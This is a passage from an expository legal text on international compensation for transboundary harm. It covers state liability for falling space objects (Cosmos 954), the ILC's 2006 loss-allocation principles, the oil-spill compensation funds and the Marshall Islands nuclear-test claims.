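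In its judgment, the International Court of Justice was more generous than the *Trail Smelter* tribunal about the cost of investigation. Nicaragua objected that Costa Rica's satellite reports were an expense of bringing the case, which was the tribunal's reason for refusing such costs in *Trail Smelter*. The Court still awarded the full $15,804 for a report that assessed the damage, and a third of the cost of a second report because only one of its three sections was relevant. If later courts follow this approach, victims of harm that is hard to trace will have a better chance of recovering the cost of proving it.

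Nicaragua paid the full amount on 8 March 2018, according to ESCR-Net, a network of human rights groups. Costa Rica had brought the case in November 2010 and waited more than seven years for less than $400,000, even though Nicaragua was clearly responsible for the digging.

### Accidents despite care

The main weakness of a due diligence rule for victims is that a careful state owes them nothing for an accident, such as a tank splitting along a hidden flaw. The Seabed Disputes Chamber recognised the same gap in deep-sea mining, where a company might be unable to pay for damage and its sponsoring state might have done nothing wrong. The Chamber suggested a trust fund to cover such losses but did not make the sponsoring state liable for them.

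Defenders of the rule can reply that few states are careful in every respect, and that the procedural duties make lapses easier to prove. A court may struggle to decide whether a tank was safe enough, but it can easily tell whether the state carried out an assessment or sent a notice. Yet Uruguay breached procedural duties over the mill, and Costa Rica did so over the road, and neither had to pay compensation. Those cases leave open whether a state must pay when such a breach is followed by serious harm, because neither complaining state had proved serious harm.

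Even if the harm is serious, the victims would have to show that the missing step contributed to it. Suppose the upstream state approved the tanks without any assessment. If a proper assessment would have led it to move them away from the river, its breach helped cause the poisoning and it should pay. If the tanks would have stood in the same place and split along the same hidden flaw, the missing assessment made no difference, and the town might get only a declaration that the state had acted wrongly.

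The rising standard of care probably does more to narrow the gap. When an activity could kill thousands of people, the state must take so many precautions that a serious accident will often reveal one it neglected. The victims would still need evidence of the neglect, and the state they accuse would hold most of it. Courts can help by drawing inferences, as in *Corfu Channel*, and the International Court of Justice has accepted that it may relax the burden of proof where the accused state is better placed to establish the facts. But some gap remains, because the Commission stated explicitly that the state of origin does not bear the risk of unforeseeable consequences.

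## Absolute liability for space objects

A careful state usually owes nothing for an accident abroad, but space objects are an exception. If part of a rocket falls on a house in another country, the state that launched it must pay for the damage, however carefully it planned the flight. This duty comes from the *Convention on the International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), or Liability Convention. The treaty database LegaCarta lists 94 parties (*Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects*). As of 2008, the parties included every space power (Pedrazzi (2008), in *Outer Space, Liability for Damage*).

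### Who counts as a launching state

Liability falls on the "launching state", which Article I defines as any state that launches an object, procures its launch, or whose territory or facility is used for the launch. One launch can therefore have several launching states. For example, if one state pays a second to launch a satellite from the territory of a third, and the rocket falls on a town in a fourth, the fourth can claim full compensation from any of the other three. The state that pays can then seek contributions from the other launching states (Article V).

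The Convention does not mention private companies. This rarely matters, because the state from whose territory a company launches is liable. A company that launches from a ship on the high seas is a harder case. Most lawyers deal with it through Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which makes states responsible for their "national activities" in space and requires them to authorise and supervise private ones.

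According to Pedrazzi, the prevailing view is that Article VI attributes all private space activity to the state, which the ordinary rules on attribution would not do. The article was a compromise between the United States, which wanted companies to be free to use space, and the Soviet Union, which wanted to ban them from it. Pedrazzi had earlier defended a narrower reading, under which a state that properly supervised a company could escape responsibility for the company's breaches.

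### What the victim's state must prove

A launching state is absolutely liable for damage its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight (Article II). The claimant must show that the object came from that state and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If one state's satellite hits another's in orbit, the claimant must also prove fault (Article III), which is difficult because there are no clear standards of care for operating in orbit. The difference between the two rules makes sense because both satellite owners chose to take part in a risky activity and the people below did not. If the wreckage lands on a third country, both launching states are absolutely liable to it, and they divide the compensation according to fault, or equally if nobody can establish fault (Article IV).

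A launching state can escape absolute liability only to the extent that it proves the damage resulted from gross negligence, or from conduct intended to cause damage, by the claimant state or the people it represents (Liability Convention, Article VI). It loses this defence if its own activity broke international law. A natural event, such as a lightning strike on the rocket, would not excuse it.

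The Convention does not protect the launching state's own nationals, or foreigners who are helping to operate the object or are near the launch or recovery site at that state's invitation (Article VII). It covers death, injury, harm to health, and loss of or damage to property. Compensation is uncapped and must restore victims to the condition they would have been in without the damage (Article XII).

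Canada wanted the law of the victim's own country to determine the amount of compensation, so that people hit by a satellite would not receive less than people hurt in an ordinary accident. The drafters instead chose international law and "the principles of justice and equity". When the UN General Assembly approved the text in 1971 by 93 votes to none, Canada abstained, along with Iran, Japan and Sweden (Schwartz and Berlin 1982, *After the Fall*).

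### How a claim proceeds

Only states can claim under the Convention, and they do so through diplomatic channels. The rules are less strict than those for ordinary espousal. If the victim's state of nationality does not claim, the state where the damage happened may do so, and if neither claims, the state where the victim permanently lives may. No one has to go to the launching state's courts first, but a state cannot claim for damage that is already the subject of a case there.

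Under Article X of the Liability Convention, the claimant has one year to present a claim, starting from the date of the damage or the identification of the launching state. If it did not know about the damage or could not identify the launching state, the year runs from when it learned these facts or reasonably should have. It can revise the amount later if the full extent of the damage is not yet clear.

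If a year of negotiation produces no settlement, either state can require a Claims Commission. Each state appoints one member, and together they choose a chairman. If they fail to agree, the UN Secretary-General can appoint the chairman. If one state refuses to appoint its member, the chairman can decide the case alone. A launching state therefore cannot prevent a decision, but the award is binding only if both states have agreed that it will be. Otherwise it is a recommendation, which they must consider in good faith.

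Pedrazzi considers this the Convention's main flaw. The Commission must publish its award, so a state that ignored it would at least do so openly. No Claims Commission has ever sat, so no state has yet had to decide whether to follow an award.

### The crash of Cosmos 954

The Soviet Union launched Cosmos 954, a military satellite with a nuclear reactor, in September 1977. On 24 January 1978 it broke up over Canada, scattering radioactive debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. The Soviet Union had not warned Canada that the satellite was about to come down. Later that day the Soviet ambassador said that the reactor's design ensured its complete destruction on re-entry and that any pollution would be local and insignificant.

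Canada described the search for debris in its statement of claim, published with the *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981). The armed forces and the Atomic Energy Control Board searched from the air and on the ground until October, under the name Operation Morning Light. All but two of the fragments that searchers recovered were radioactive, some lethally so. Canada accepted American help but declined a Soviet offer to send specialists.

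| Phase of the operation | Total cost (C$) | Amount claimed (C$) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 January to 20 April 1978 | 12,048,239 | 4,414,349 |
| 21 April to 15 October 1978 | 1,921,905 | 1,626,826 |
| Total | 13,970,144 | 6,041,175 |

Canada claimed less than half of what it had spent because it included only incremental costs, leaving out what it would have paid for the same people and equipment anyway. The International Court of Justice later took a similar approach when it refused to compensate Costa Rica for regular salaries. Canada also excluded the American contribution, which Schwartz and Berlin put at about $3 million, and did not ask for interest. It presented the claim on 23 January 1979, one day before the anniversary of the crash.

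### Canada's legal arguments

The main difficulty for Canada was that the debris had not injured anyone or broken anything. Canada argued that radioactive fragments had damaged property under the Convention by making part of its territory unfit for use, and that it had a duty to limit that damage by finding and removing them. The legal scholar Haanappel objected that Canada had spent the money on preventing potential damage, which the Convention did not cover.

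In reply, Schwartz and Berlin imagined an army that strays across a border while practising with landmines and cannot say where it left them. Nobody can safely use any of the land until someone has searched all of it, so the whole area loses value, even if it contains only a few mines. Searching the empty parts repairs the damage just as removing the mines does. The analogy is good, although the loss is smaller where hardly anyone uses the land. At Baker Lake, near one end of the debris field, the land was useful to local people, who asked what the radiation would do to the caribou, the fish and themselves.

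Canada also argued that the satellite's entry alone had violated its sovereignty. Schwartz and Berlin thought this argument extremely weak. The Convention's definition of damage does not include an affront to a state, and during the drafting the Soviet delegate had opposed allowing even nominal damages.

Canada's third argument was that absolute liability had become a general principle of international law for activities with "a high degree of risk". If so, a state might have to pay for any nuclear or chemical accident that harmed its neighbours. But the treaties Canada could cite showed only that states had accepted strict rules for particular activities, and the International Law Commission's later failure to agree on a general rule of state liability suggests that governments did not share Canada's view.

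### The 1981 settlement

Negotiations began in February 1980, and the two governments signed a protocol in Moscow on 2 April 1981. The Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half the claim and just over a fifth of what the operation had cost Canada. The official text, reproduced in UNOOSA's *Disintegration of COSMOS 954 over Canadian territory in 1978* (1981), has three short articles, which describe the payment as a "full and final settlement" and mention neither the Convention nor liability.

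The settlement therefore shows that a powerful state was willing to pay for a clean-up, but not that it accepted a legal duty to do so. It also does not show which of Canada's costs the Soviet Union thought it should cover. In 1992, the UN General Assembly adopted principles on nuclear power in space that largely settle which costs should be covered. Compensation includes properly documented costs of search, recovery and clean-up, as well as the cost of help from other countries. The principles are not binding, but they support a claim like Canada's. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, by contrast, Canada did not have to pay what the United States spent on investigating the fumes.

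### Why states accepted the rule for space

Pedrazzi suggests that the Convention rests on fairly sharing the losses from an activity that is dangerous but benefits humanity. Many people would say the same of nuclear power or the chemical industry, so this does not explain why governments accepted absolute liability for space but not for those industries. The practical circumstances of the early 1970s probably explain more.

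Governments ran the space programmes, so they would mostly be paying for their own accidents rather than those of private businesses. Only a few states launched space objects, so the rule protected all the governments that voted for it while placing a burden on very few of them.

Damage from a satellite was also comparatively easy to trace to a state. At Trail, scientists spent years working out where the fumes went and what they had killed. A piece of a satellite is a solid object that came from one of a few countries, and one of the fragments in Canada had Cyrillic letters on it. People on the ground do nothing to contribute to the accident, so there is little to argue about in their conduct.

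Most importantly, states did not expect to pay much. Schwartz and Berlin cite a 1979 newspaper count of at least 45 cases in which one country's space debris had been found in another. The only casualty was a Cuban cow. When the American space station Skylab was about to fall that July, NASA's general counsel could safely promise that the United States would pay for any damage. Skylab came down over the Indian Ocean and the Australian desert, and Australia never made a claim. If a launching state faced an enormous bill, it could refuse to be bound by the award.

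Few other dangerous activities meet all these conditions. Chemical plants, for example, are numerous and mostly privately owned, their pollution can mix with pollution from other sources, and a serious accident can cost far more than repairing a damaged roof.

### How governments pass the cost to companies

Private companies now carry out much of the activity for which states are liable. American companies made 154 launches in 2024, nearly 60 per cent of the world total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025). The United States is liable for damage those launches cause abroad. Partly because of this liability, Congress set up a system in 1988 that divides the cost of damage between launch companies and the government.

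A company needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to launch from the United States, and American companies also need one to launch elsewhere. Before a launch, the FAA estimates the "maximum probable loss", the largest loss to outsiders that has at least a one in ten million chance of happening. The company must normally insure against that loss. As of August 2026, the regulations in eCFR's *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities* cap the required cover at $500 million for third-party claims and $100 million for damage to government property, or less if the market does not offer that much at a reasonable price. The policy must also protect the United States government, so the insurer should pay the first part of a claim that would otherwise fall on taxpayers.

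If third-party claims exceed the insurance, the government may pay up to another $1.5 billion, adjusted for inflation since 1989. *Commercial Space Launches*, an older report by the Government Accountability Office, put this government cover at about $2.7 billion, when the required insurance averaged about $99 million a launch. Insurers were generally willing to cover up to $500 million, so they could have taken on some of the government's share. Launch companies warned that ending the federal cover could raise their prices.

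Under the United States Code's *Paying claims exceeding liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements*, the federal government pays only to the extent that Congress has provided the money or passes a law providing for payment. The arrangement was due to end in September 2025, but SpaceNews reported that a defence act had extended it to September 2028.

This system does not cover everything the United States could owe under the Convention. FAA's *Financial Responsibility* warns that the maximum probable loss is not the maximum possible loss, and the Convention sets no limit on compensation. The required insurance for an orbital launch can end about 30 days after the rocket releases its payload, although the spent parts may stay in orbit for years before they fall. The company may remain answerable to the government for losses from the launch, but by then it may have no insurance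 for them or may no longer exist.

Estonia's cabinet backed a bill in November 2026 that would let the state recover the full amount of an international compensation payment from a satellite operator, even if the operator was not at fault (Teige (2026), *Satellite Damage Beyond Insurance*). Operators would normally need €60 million of insurance per incident and would owe any compensation above the insured amount themselves.

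### Debris on foreign soil since 2024

Falling debris is becoming more common. The United States Space Force issued alerts for nearly 820 objects entering the atmosphere in 2025, up from 110 a decade earlier, according to The Irish Times' *Watch the skies* (2026), republished from The New York Times. Objects of a tonne or more come down about once a week, mostly burning up or landing in the sea.

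On 30 December 2024, a metal ring taller than a man fell on farmland at Mukuku in Kenya. Early media reports linked it to an Indian rocket, but months later the Kenyan authorities confirmed that it came from a French rocket that had put an American television satellite into orbit more than 16 years earlier. Daniel Maanzo, the area's senator, said the impact had damaged nearby homes. By August 2026 Kenya had made no formal request for compensation, according to the French foreign ministry, and the villagers had received nothing.

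Kenya and France are both parties to the Convention, so Kenya seems to have a good claim if it can prove the damage to the homes. Maanzo said the government had told people that it first had to identify the owner as "the source of negligence". Kenya did have to identify the launching state, but it would not have to prove negligence. The larger obstacle now may be the one-year limit on claims, which began to run no later than when Kenya knew, or should have known, that the ring was French.

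Uganda is in a weaker legal position because it has not joined the Liability Convention. In November 2024, its investigators concluded that debris that damaged property in western Uganda in May 2023 most likely came from SpaceX, the American company. According to McGill University's *Space Object Liability Beyond the Space Treaties*, Uganda would have to rely on the Outer Space Treaty, American law, or general international law, under which it might have to prove fault.

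Other countries have had near misses. A piece of SpaceX metal was found on a Canadian farm in 2024, and part of a SpaceX rocket landed near a busy shopping mall in Poznań, Poland, in early 2025. Miners found burning debris on a desert road in Western Australia in October 2025. In the Philippines, thirteen rocket pieces have washed ashore in four years, most of them with Chinese markings. None of these incidents is known to have led to a formal claim. Cosmos 954 remains the only known case of one state claiming compensation from another for damage caused by a space object.

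The losses so far have probably been too small for governments to think a diplomatic claim worthwhile, but that could change if debris kills someone. *The risk of space debris falling to Earth and causing deaths* (David, 2026) reports that the chance of a casualty is still low compared with everyday risks but has risen with the number of launches. A study for the FAA estimated that falling pieces of SpaceX's satellites could be causing one death or injury every two years by 2035. SpaceX disputed the study and for a time said that its returning satellites burned up completely, but it now accepts that about 5 per cent of the mass of some of them may survive.

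A falling space object can cost a country money even if it lands elsewhere. In January 2026, the upper stage of a Chinese Zhuque-3 rocket, weighing about 11 tonnes, passed over Europe on its last orbits. Before it fell into the ocean, space agencies tracked it for four days and British officials asked mobile networks to test the emergency alert system. In 1982, Schwartz and Berlin considered a similar case, in which a country under Skylab's path took extensive precautions but was not hit. They thought the country might have a valid claim for its costs, but that most governments would spend so little that claiming it back would look petty.

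## The 2006 principles on allocating loss

In 1973, the UN General Assembly recommended a study of liability for lawful activities, according to the United Nations' *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities*. The International Law Commission put the subject on its agenda in 1978 and finished in 2006 with eight principles. They cover cases that a due diligence rule leaves out, where a state takes proper care but people abroad are harmed anyway. The principles do not make the state of origin liable for the loss. The operator pays first, its industry may contribute further money, and the state should ensure that more is available if these funds are not enough.

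### Why the Commission moved away from state liability

Robert Quentin-Baxter, the first rapporteur on the subject, wrote in 1982 that "an innocent victim should not be left to bear loss or injury". This left open who should bear it instead. His successor, Julio Barboza, first chose the state of origin, and later chose to divide the loss between the state and the operator.

The International Law Commission's *Report of the Working Group on International Liability for Injurious Consequences* (1996) contains a complete draft by a working group that Barboza chaired. Article 5 provided for "compensation or other relief" for significant transboundary harm but did not specify who owed it. The state of origin and the affected state would negotiate the amount, considering ten factors, including how careful the state of origin had been, what it knew, how much each state gained from the activity, and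 whether the victims could get compensation elsewhere. The only firm guidance was that victims should not bear "the entire loss". Victims would have depended on the two governments reaching a deal, and the draft would have allowed a deal that left them with most of the loss.

The Commission had no time to debate this draft in detail in 1996. It dealt with prevention first, finishing those articles in 2001, and then returned to liability. By then the rapporteur was Pemmaraju Sreenivasa Rao.

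By 2006 the International Law Commission had given up on a general rule of state liability. In its commentary to the *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006), the Commission observed that states had accepted such liability essentially only for space activities. Treaties on other dangerous activities mostly made the operator liable, and the Commission thought that whoever creates a high risk for profit should bear the consequences. It also relied on the "polluter pays" principle, under which the price of an activity should include the cost of the pollution it causes.

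Governments discussed a first version of the principles in 2004 in the Sixth Committee, the General Assembly's legal committee. According to the UN Secretariat's *Topical summary of the discussion held in the Sixth Committee* (2005), some thought the draft gave the state too large a role, since private companies carried out most of the activities. They disliked a paragraph on extra money from the state of origin because it contained a "hint of residual State liability", and one suggestion was to restrict the paragraph to ultra-hazardous activities. Another objection was that strict liability for all significant damage was "very sweeping", because existing treaties imposed it only for certain activities and usually capped it.

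Other governments thought the state should do more because the state, not the company, was the main subject of international law. They argued that the state already had a prima facie duty to compensate, based on the duty in *Corfu Channel* not to knowingly let its territory be used against the rights of other states. It could then recover the money from the operator. Some also preferred an alternative proposed by Rao that would have let victims claim directly against the operator. Under the version the Commission chose, victims must wait for each state to pass the necessary laws.

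The final text kept both strict liability and the disputed paragraph about extra money.

### Damage and operators

Principle 1 gives the principles the same scope as the 2001 articles, so they cover only harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences. Principle 2 defines damage as significant damage to people, property or the environment. This includes death and injury, loss of property (including cultural heritage), harm to the environment itself, and the reasonable cost of restoring the environment and responding to the accident.

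Some governments objected to the word "significant". They pointed out that the *Trail Smelter* tribunal had compensated damage to land without applying such a threshold, and that the conventions on oil pollution and nuclear accidents have none. The International Law Commission defended the threshold as a way to stop frivolous claims.

The inclusion of environmental damage is more important. After the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* was wrecked off Brittany in 1978, French local authorities and businesses sued its owner and the owner's parent company in the United States. The court awarded about $85 million, including $39 million in interest, but nothing for the species the oil killed along the shore, because nobody owned them and so nobody had standing to claim for them. Under Principle 2, the loss would count as damage, but someone would still need the right to claim for it.

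In 2004, some governments doubted that international law supported claims for environmental damage and thought the losses too hard to price. The International Court of Justice has since partly answered these objections by ordering Nicaragua to compensate Costa Rica for damage to its wetland, though in that case Nicaragua had acted wrongfully.

Economic losses may also be easier to recover than they were in *Trail Smelter*. The 2004 draft covered income lost because of damage to the environment, which several governments welcomed with fishing and tourism in mind. A hotel that lost guests because of the solvent spill would have a better claim under this approach if it could show a clear link to the spill.

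The operator is whoever in fact had "command or control of the activity", so a parent company or a state can be the operator if it controls the plant. An employee who turns the wrong valve is not an operator. The Commission accepted that a treaty could make someone else liable, such as a ship's owner rather than the charterer using it. It thought the liable party should be the one that best controls the risk or is able to pay.

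### Principle 4 and the solvent spill

Principle 4 sets out what a state of origin should do to make "prompt and adequate compensation" available. In the solvent example, the losses were $100 million and the company could pay only $30 million. Suppose the upstream state had followed Principle 4 before it licensed the tanks.

Under the principles, the company would have been liable without proof of fault. The International Law Commission considered it unjust to expect victims to prove carelessness when the technology is complex and the industry keeps its workings secret. The town would still have had to prove that the solvent caused its losses. The Commission adopted no test for causation, which it called a "highly discretionary and unpredictable" branch of law, although some governments had asked it to ease the victims' burden of proof.

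The state could allow the company some defences. Treaties commonly excuse an operator if the damage resulted from war, an exceptional natural event, an order from authorities in the injured state, or a third party's deliberate wrongdoing. The state could also cap what the company owes. Supporters say caps make the risk insurable and are a fair exchange for strict liability. But the Commission warned that a cap set too low could become "a licence to pollute". Any cap or defence must be consistent with the aim of compensating victims promptly and adequately.

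Next, the state would have required the company to carry insurance or another financial guarantee. This is probably the most useful step, because the money does not depend on the company's own wealth. But insurers must be able to estimate the risk, including how many people abroad might claim. Suppose the required policy raised the amount the company could pay from $30 million to $60 million.

"In appropriate cases", the state should also require an industry-wide fund at the national level. If chemical companies had paid into one and it provided another $20 million, the town would have $80 million.

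The remaining $20 million falls under paragraph 5 of Principle 4, which governments had disputed. If these measures do not adequately compensate the victims, the state of origin should ensure that more money is available. The state does not necessarily have to provide the money itself. According to the UN Secretariat, the commentary to the 2004 version reflected an understanding that the paragraph did not require government funds.

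The upstream state might not have to provide the last $20 million. The Commission explained that compensation can be adequate without being full, as long as it is not arbitrary or grossly disproportionate to the damage. A government could reasonably argue that $80 million for a loss of $100 million meets that standard. By contrast, a state that owes reparation for a wrongful act must pay in full.

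### Response, remedies and further agreements

Under Principle 3, the purposes of the text are to compensate victims and protect the environment. The other four principles cover what happens after an accident and how states should implement the scheme.

Under Principle 5, the state of origin must promptly notify every state the accident may affect and ensure a response. The affected states must also take all feasible steps to limit the damage, so the downstream government could not leave the town's intake pumps running and then claim compensation for the extra damage.

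Principle 6 gives foreign victims equal access to remedies. Their remedies in the state where the accident happened should be no less prompt, adequate and effective than those available to that state's own people after the same accident. Equal access would not help much if that state treated its own people badly, so the principle also requires states to give their courts the necessary jurisdiction and to ensure that effective remedies exist. Victims should get the information they need to pursue a claim, and they can still seek remedies elsewhere, such as in their own courts.

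Under Principle 7, states should make every effort to conclude agreements on particular hazardous activities. Where appropriate, these agreements should provide for extra compensation funded by industry, governments or both. Principle 8 calls on states to pass the laws needed to implement the principles and forbids discrimination based on nationality, domicile or residence.

### How the oil-pollution funds divide a loss

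The international conventions on oil spills from tankers, which predate the principles, show how such a division works in practice. At the 1969 conference that drew up the first liability convention, governments considered making the shipowner, the cargo owner, or both liable. They compromised on strict liability for the shipowner, who must insure against it. The oil industry also contributes, because companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea pay for the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds.

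The limits are in special drawing rights (SDR), an International Monetary Fund unit worth somewhat more than a US dollar. After the tanker *Erika* sank off France in 1999, governments raised the shipowner's maximum from 59.7 million to 89.77 million SDR, with effect from November 2003. The combined limit for the owner and the 1992 Fund rose from 135 million to 203 million. A 2003 protocol added the Supplementary Fund, which raises the total to 750 million for damage in states that have joined it.

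Suppose that a very large tanker breaks up at sea and its oil causes 400 million SDR of damage along another country's coast.

| Source of money | Limit, including earlier payments (million SDR) | Payment (million SDR) | Loss still unpaid (million SDR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipowner and insurer | 89.77 | 89.77 | 310.23 |
| 1992 Fund | 203 | 113.23 | 197 |
| Supplementary Fund | 750 | 197 | 0 |

If the coastal state has joined the Supplementary Fund, the victims recover everything. If it belongs only to the 1992 Fund, compensation is capped at 203 million and each claimant gets about 51 per cent of its claim. Under the limits in force before November 2003, each would have got about 34 per cent.

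The state whose flag the tanker flies pays nothing in either case, although it would count as a state of origin under the 2006 principles. One government noted in 2004 that recent practice had three levels of funding: the polluter, a collective fund and the state. It added that state funding was exceptional and found mainly in treaties on nuclear accidents. The oil conventions have two levels of industry funding and no state guarantee.

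The funds have also taken a narrower view of environmental damage than the principles. A 1980 resolution ruled out compensation based on an "abstract quantification of damage" from theoretical models. Costa Rica relied heavily on such estimates in its claim for damage to its wetland, and the International Court of Justice awarded it some compensation even though the court rejected the method.

Oil suits this kind of scheme unusually well because spills are common enough for insurers to price, and the companies that buy the oil are easy to identify and charge. One government complained in 2004 that the Lugano Convention, a European treaty covering many dangerous activities, had been unsuccessful because it defined environmental damage so broadly. This suggests that governments may be less willing to accept the Commission's general model than a treaty about one industry.

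### Legal status

The principles do not bind states. The Commission wrote them as a declaration, partly to avoid having to harmonise national laws. The Centre for International Law's *2006 Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* (2006) reproduces the full text, which uses "should" in nearly all of Principle 4. The text uses "shall" for the duties to notify other states of an accident, to give courts jurisdiction and to avoid discrimination, but a declaration cannot make these duties binding.

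The General Assembly annexed the principles to resolution 61/36 in December 2006. It last reviewed them in the UN General Assembly's *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities* (2022), which commended them to governments "once again" and invited further comments on what to do with them. The UN Sixth Committee's *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities* (2022) records that the committee had approved the draft resolution without a vote. The Assembly had considered the subject every three years since 2010, but it set the next discussion for five years later, in the session that opens in September 2027.

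The 2022 vote passed easily, but states disagreed about whether the articles and principles should become binding. In the debate, summarised in the United Nations' *Sixth Committee Speakers Remain Undecided about Best Use of Draft Texts*, Egypt called for a binding convention and Mexico for a binding regime. Sierra Leone said the texts were a good basis for a convention and referred to the Committee's reputation as a graveyard for the Commission's work. The United States and Türkiye wanted both texts to stay as they were. New Zealand, speaking also for Australia and Canada, agreed, and saw "little to be gained" from a convention because courts and governments already used the texts as guidance.

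A principle could still bind states if it matched customary law. The International Law Commission deliberately left open whether these principles did. Its commentary notes that some writers regard the duty to ensure compensation as custom, and traces the idea back to *Trail Smelter*. That case is weak support, because Canada had agreed by treaty to pay. In 2004, several governments said that parts of the draft lacked general acceptance in state practice, and some wanted to prevent anyone from reading it as a codification of custom. In the same year, a tribunal in a dispute between France and the Netherlands over Rhine pollution held that "polluter pays" was not part of general international law.

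The duty to notify other states of an accident is more likely to be custom, because the International Court held Albania responsible in *Corfu Channel* for failing to warn ships of a known danger. But the duties that would provide money for victims, such as compulsory insurance and the state's duty to ensure extra funds, are probably not custom. If the upstream state ignored all of Principle 4, the downstream state could not bring a claim for that alone.

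### Does the state escape?

The main criticism of the principles is that they place too little responsibility on the state of origin. That state decides whether to allow the activity and collects taxes from it, yet it may owe nothing when the operator cannot pay. Speaking for small island states in 2022, Antigua and Barbuda called it "inequitable, and frankly unjust" to expect them to spend their small budgets on damage that others had caused. A government that will not have to cover the shortfall also has less reason to insist on expensive insurance before an accident.

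Defenders of the principles can answer that they do not affect claims that a state failed to exercise due diligence, so a careless state can still be made to pay. They can also argue that victims are paid sooner if they can claim against a company without proving fault or waiting for their government to take up the case. Costa Rica waited more than seven years for compensation from Nicaragua, even though a court had jurisdiction over the dispute.

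This second argument is only partly convincing. The *Amoco Cadiz* claimants sued companies, and their case took 13 years. A civil claim can be as slow as a claim between states if the defendant has good lawyers and a reason to delay. Compulsory insurance and standing funds do more to speed up compensation, because the money is already there when the accident happens. The argument is therefore much stronger for oil spills than for activities that have no such fund.

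A larger role for the state is compatible with quick payment. Under the American Superfund law, which the Commission cited, the federal government can clean up a polluted site with public money and then recover the cost from the companies responsible. A treaty could similarly have the state of origin pay foreign victims quickly and then recover the money from the company. The state would bear the risk that the company could not pay. Some governments suggested something close to this in 2004, but others resisted even a hint that public money might cover private companies' liabilities.

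## Compensation for United States nuclear testing in the Pacific

The United States government itself ran the nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands, a group of atolls in the central Pacific, so the fallout was clearly attributable to the state. When a company runs a dangerous activity, by contrast, victims abroad must first explain why a state should answer for it. The United States later accepted responsibility for compensation and financed a tribunal to decide claims, but the tribunal ran out of money after paying the owners of contaminated land only about 0.2 per cent of what it had awarded them.

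### The tests

The United States carried out 67 known nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958, according to *Addressing the challenges and barriers to the full realization and enjoyment* (OHCHR, 2024). Their combined power was more than 7,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The 167 people of Bikini left their atoll in March 1946, believing they would soon return. Some went back after American officials declared Bikini habitable in 1968, but had to leave again ten years later because caesium was building up in their bodies. The people of Enewetak, the other test site, did not return until 1980.

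The largest test, Castle Bravo, took place at Bikini on 1 March 1954. Fallout drifted over inhabited atolls to the east, where children played in it as if it were snow. The United States took two to three days to evacuate Rongelap and Utrik. It knew that radiation on Ailuk would exceed permitted limits, but never evacuated the atoll because it judged that the risk did not justify the effort. Even if the United States had only supervised the tests, it would have found it hard to defend that decision as due diligence.

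The Marshall Islands were a United Nations trust territory under American administration, so the harm was not transboundary in the usual sense, and the Marshallese had no state of their own to complain on their behalf. They petitioned the UN Trusteeship Council in 1954 and 1956 to stop the tests. The Council accepted American assurances about precautions, and the United States carried out 49 more tests.

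### The 1986 settlement

In the early 1980s, about 5,000 islanders sued in the United States Court of Claims, some for hundreds of millions of dollars. The court let several claims proceed, according to *Republic of the Marshall Islands Changed Circumstances Petition to Congress*, a Congressional Research Service study by Lum, Thomas and colleagues (2005). One claim was that the government had taken the Bikinians' land without the compensation the US Constitution requires.

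Meanwhile, the United States and the Marshall Islands were negotiating the Compact of Free Association, under which the islands became self-governing in 1986. In section 177 of the Compact, the United States accepted responsibility for compensating Marshallese citizens for the tests. The terms are in a separate Section 177 Agreement, which the two governments signed in 1983.

The United States paid $150 million into a fund. An investment manager was supposed to earn at least 12 per cent, or $18 million, a year on it, which would provide $270 million over fifteen years without using up the capital. The agreement allotted $183.75 million of the $270 million to the peoples of Bikini, Enewetak, Rongelap and Utrik, and $45.75 million to awards by a new Nuclear Claims Tribunal. The rest was for health care, monitoring and the tribunal's running costs.

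In return, the Marshall Islands agreed to "the full settlement of all claims, past, present and future" connected with the tests. American courts had to dismiss pending cases and could not hear new ones. The Marshall Islands also promised to indemnify the United States, up to $150 million, against later claims by Marshallese citizens. The money to cover a successful claim could have come from the fund for the other victims.

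The Marshall Islands espoused its people's claims, although its government had not existed when the harm happened. The islanders argued that it could not give up their claims, because a state may traditionally espouse only the claims of people who were its nationals when the injury happened. In 1987 the court called the question novel and left it undecided. The rule is meant to stop people from changing nationality to gain a stronger protector, which the Marshallese had not done, so the objection is rather technical. The better complaint is that their government was bargaining over the claims with the United States while depending on it for self-government and much of its budget, although Marshallese voters did approve the Compact in a plebiscite.

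### How the tribunal judged illness

Nobody can tell by examining a cancer whether fallout caused it. In 2004 the National Cancer Institute estimated that the roughly 14,000 people who had lived in the islands during the tests would develop about 6,130 cancers over their lifetimes, and that the tests would cause about 530 of these. If each patient had needed to show that radiation was the more likely cause, hardly any could have succeeded.

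The tribunal therefore presumed that the tests had caused a claimant's illness. Claimants had to prove only that they had lived in the Marshall Islands between July 1946 and August 1958 and had an illness on a list, which grew from 25 conditions to 35. The award was $125,000 for leukaemia, $75,000 or $100,000 for breast cancer, and $37,500 for lung cancer. Children born later to a mother who had been present could receive half. On the institute's figures, the tribunal would compensate more than ten people whose cancer had another cause for every person the tests had made ill, but it had no way to compensate only those the tests had harmed.

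The American government complained that the tribunal was too generous because it paid for conditions that American programmes did not recognise and compensated descendants whose exposure was doubtful. The objection about descendants has some merit, since scientists have not detected inherited effects of radiation in humans. The tribunal's presumption that the tests caused certain illnesses is harder for the United States to criticise, because the tribunal copied it from the American law on people living downwind of the Nevada tests.

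### How the tribunal valued the land

The tribunal based compensation for land on the rent the United States should have paid while the owners could not use it. Its appraisers estimated a yearly rent per acre and multiplied it by the acres lost. They subtracted earlier payments and the value of the atolls where the people had been living instead, and added interest on the unpaid rent. For future years, they added up the expected rents until the land was likely to be usable again, discounting later ones. At Enewetak, for example, 1,306 acres were still off limits in 1996. At $4,105 an acre, the lost rent came to about $5.4 million a year, and the tribunal valued thirty more years of it at about $50 million.

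The awards also covered the cost of making the atolls safe and the hardships of exile.

| | Enewetak, 2000 | Bikini, 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost use of land | $244 million | $278 million |
| Clean-up and restoration | $107.8 million | $251.5 million |
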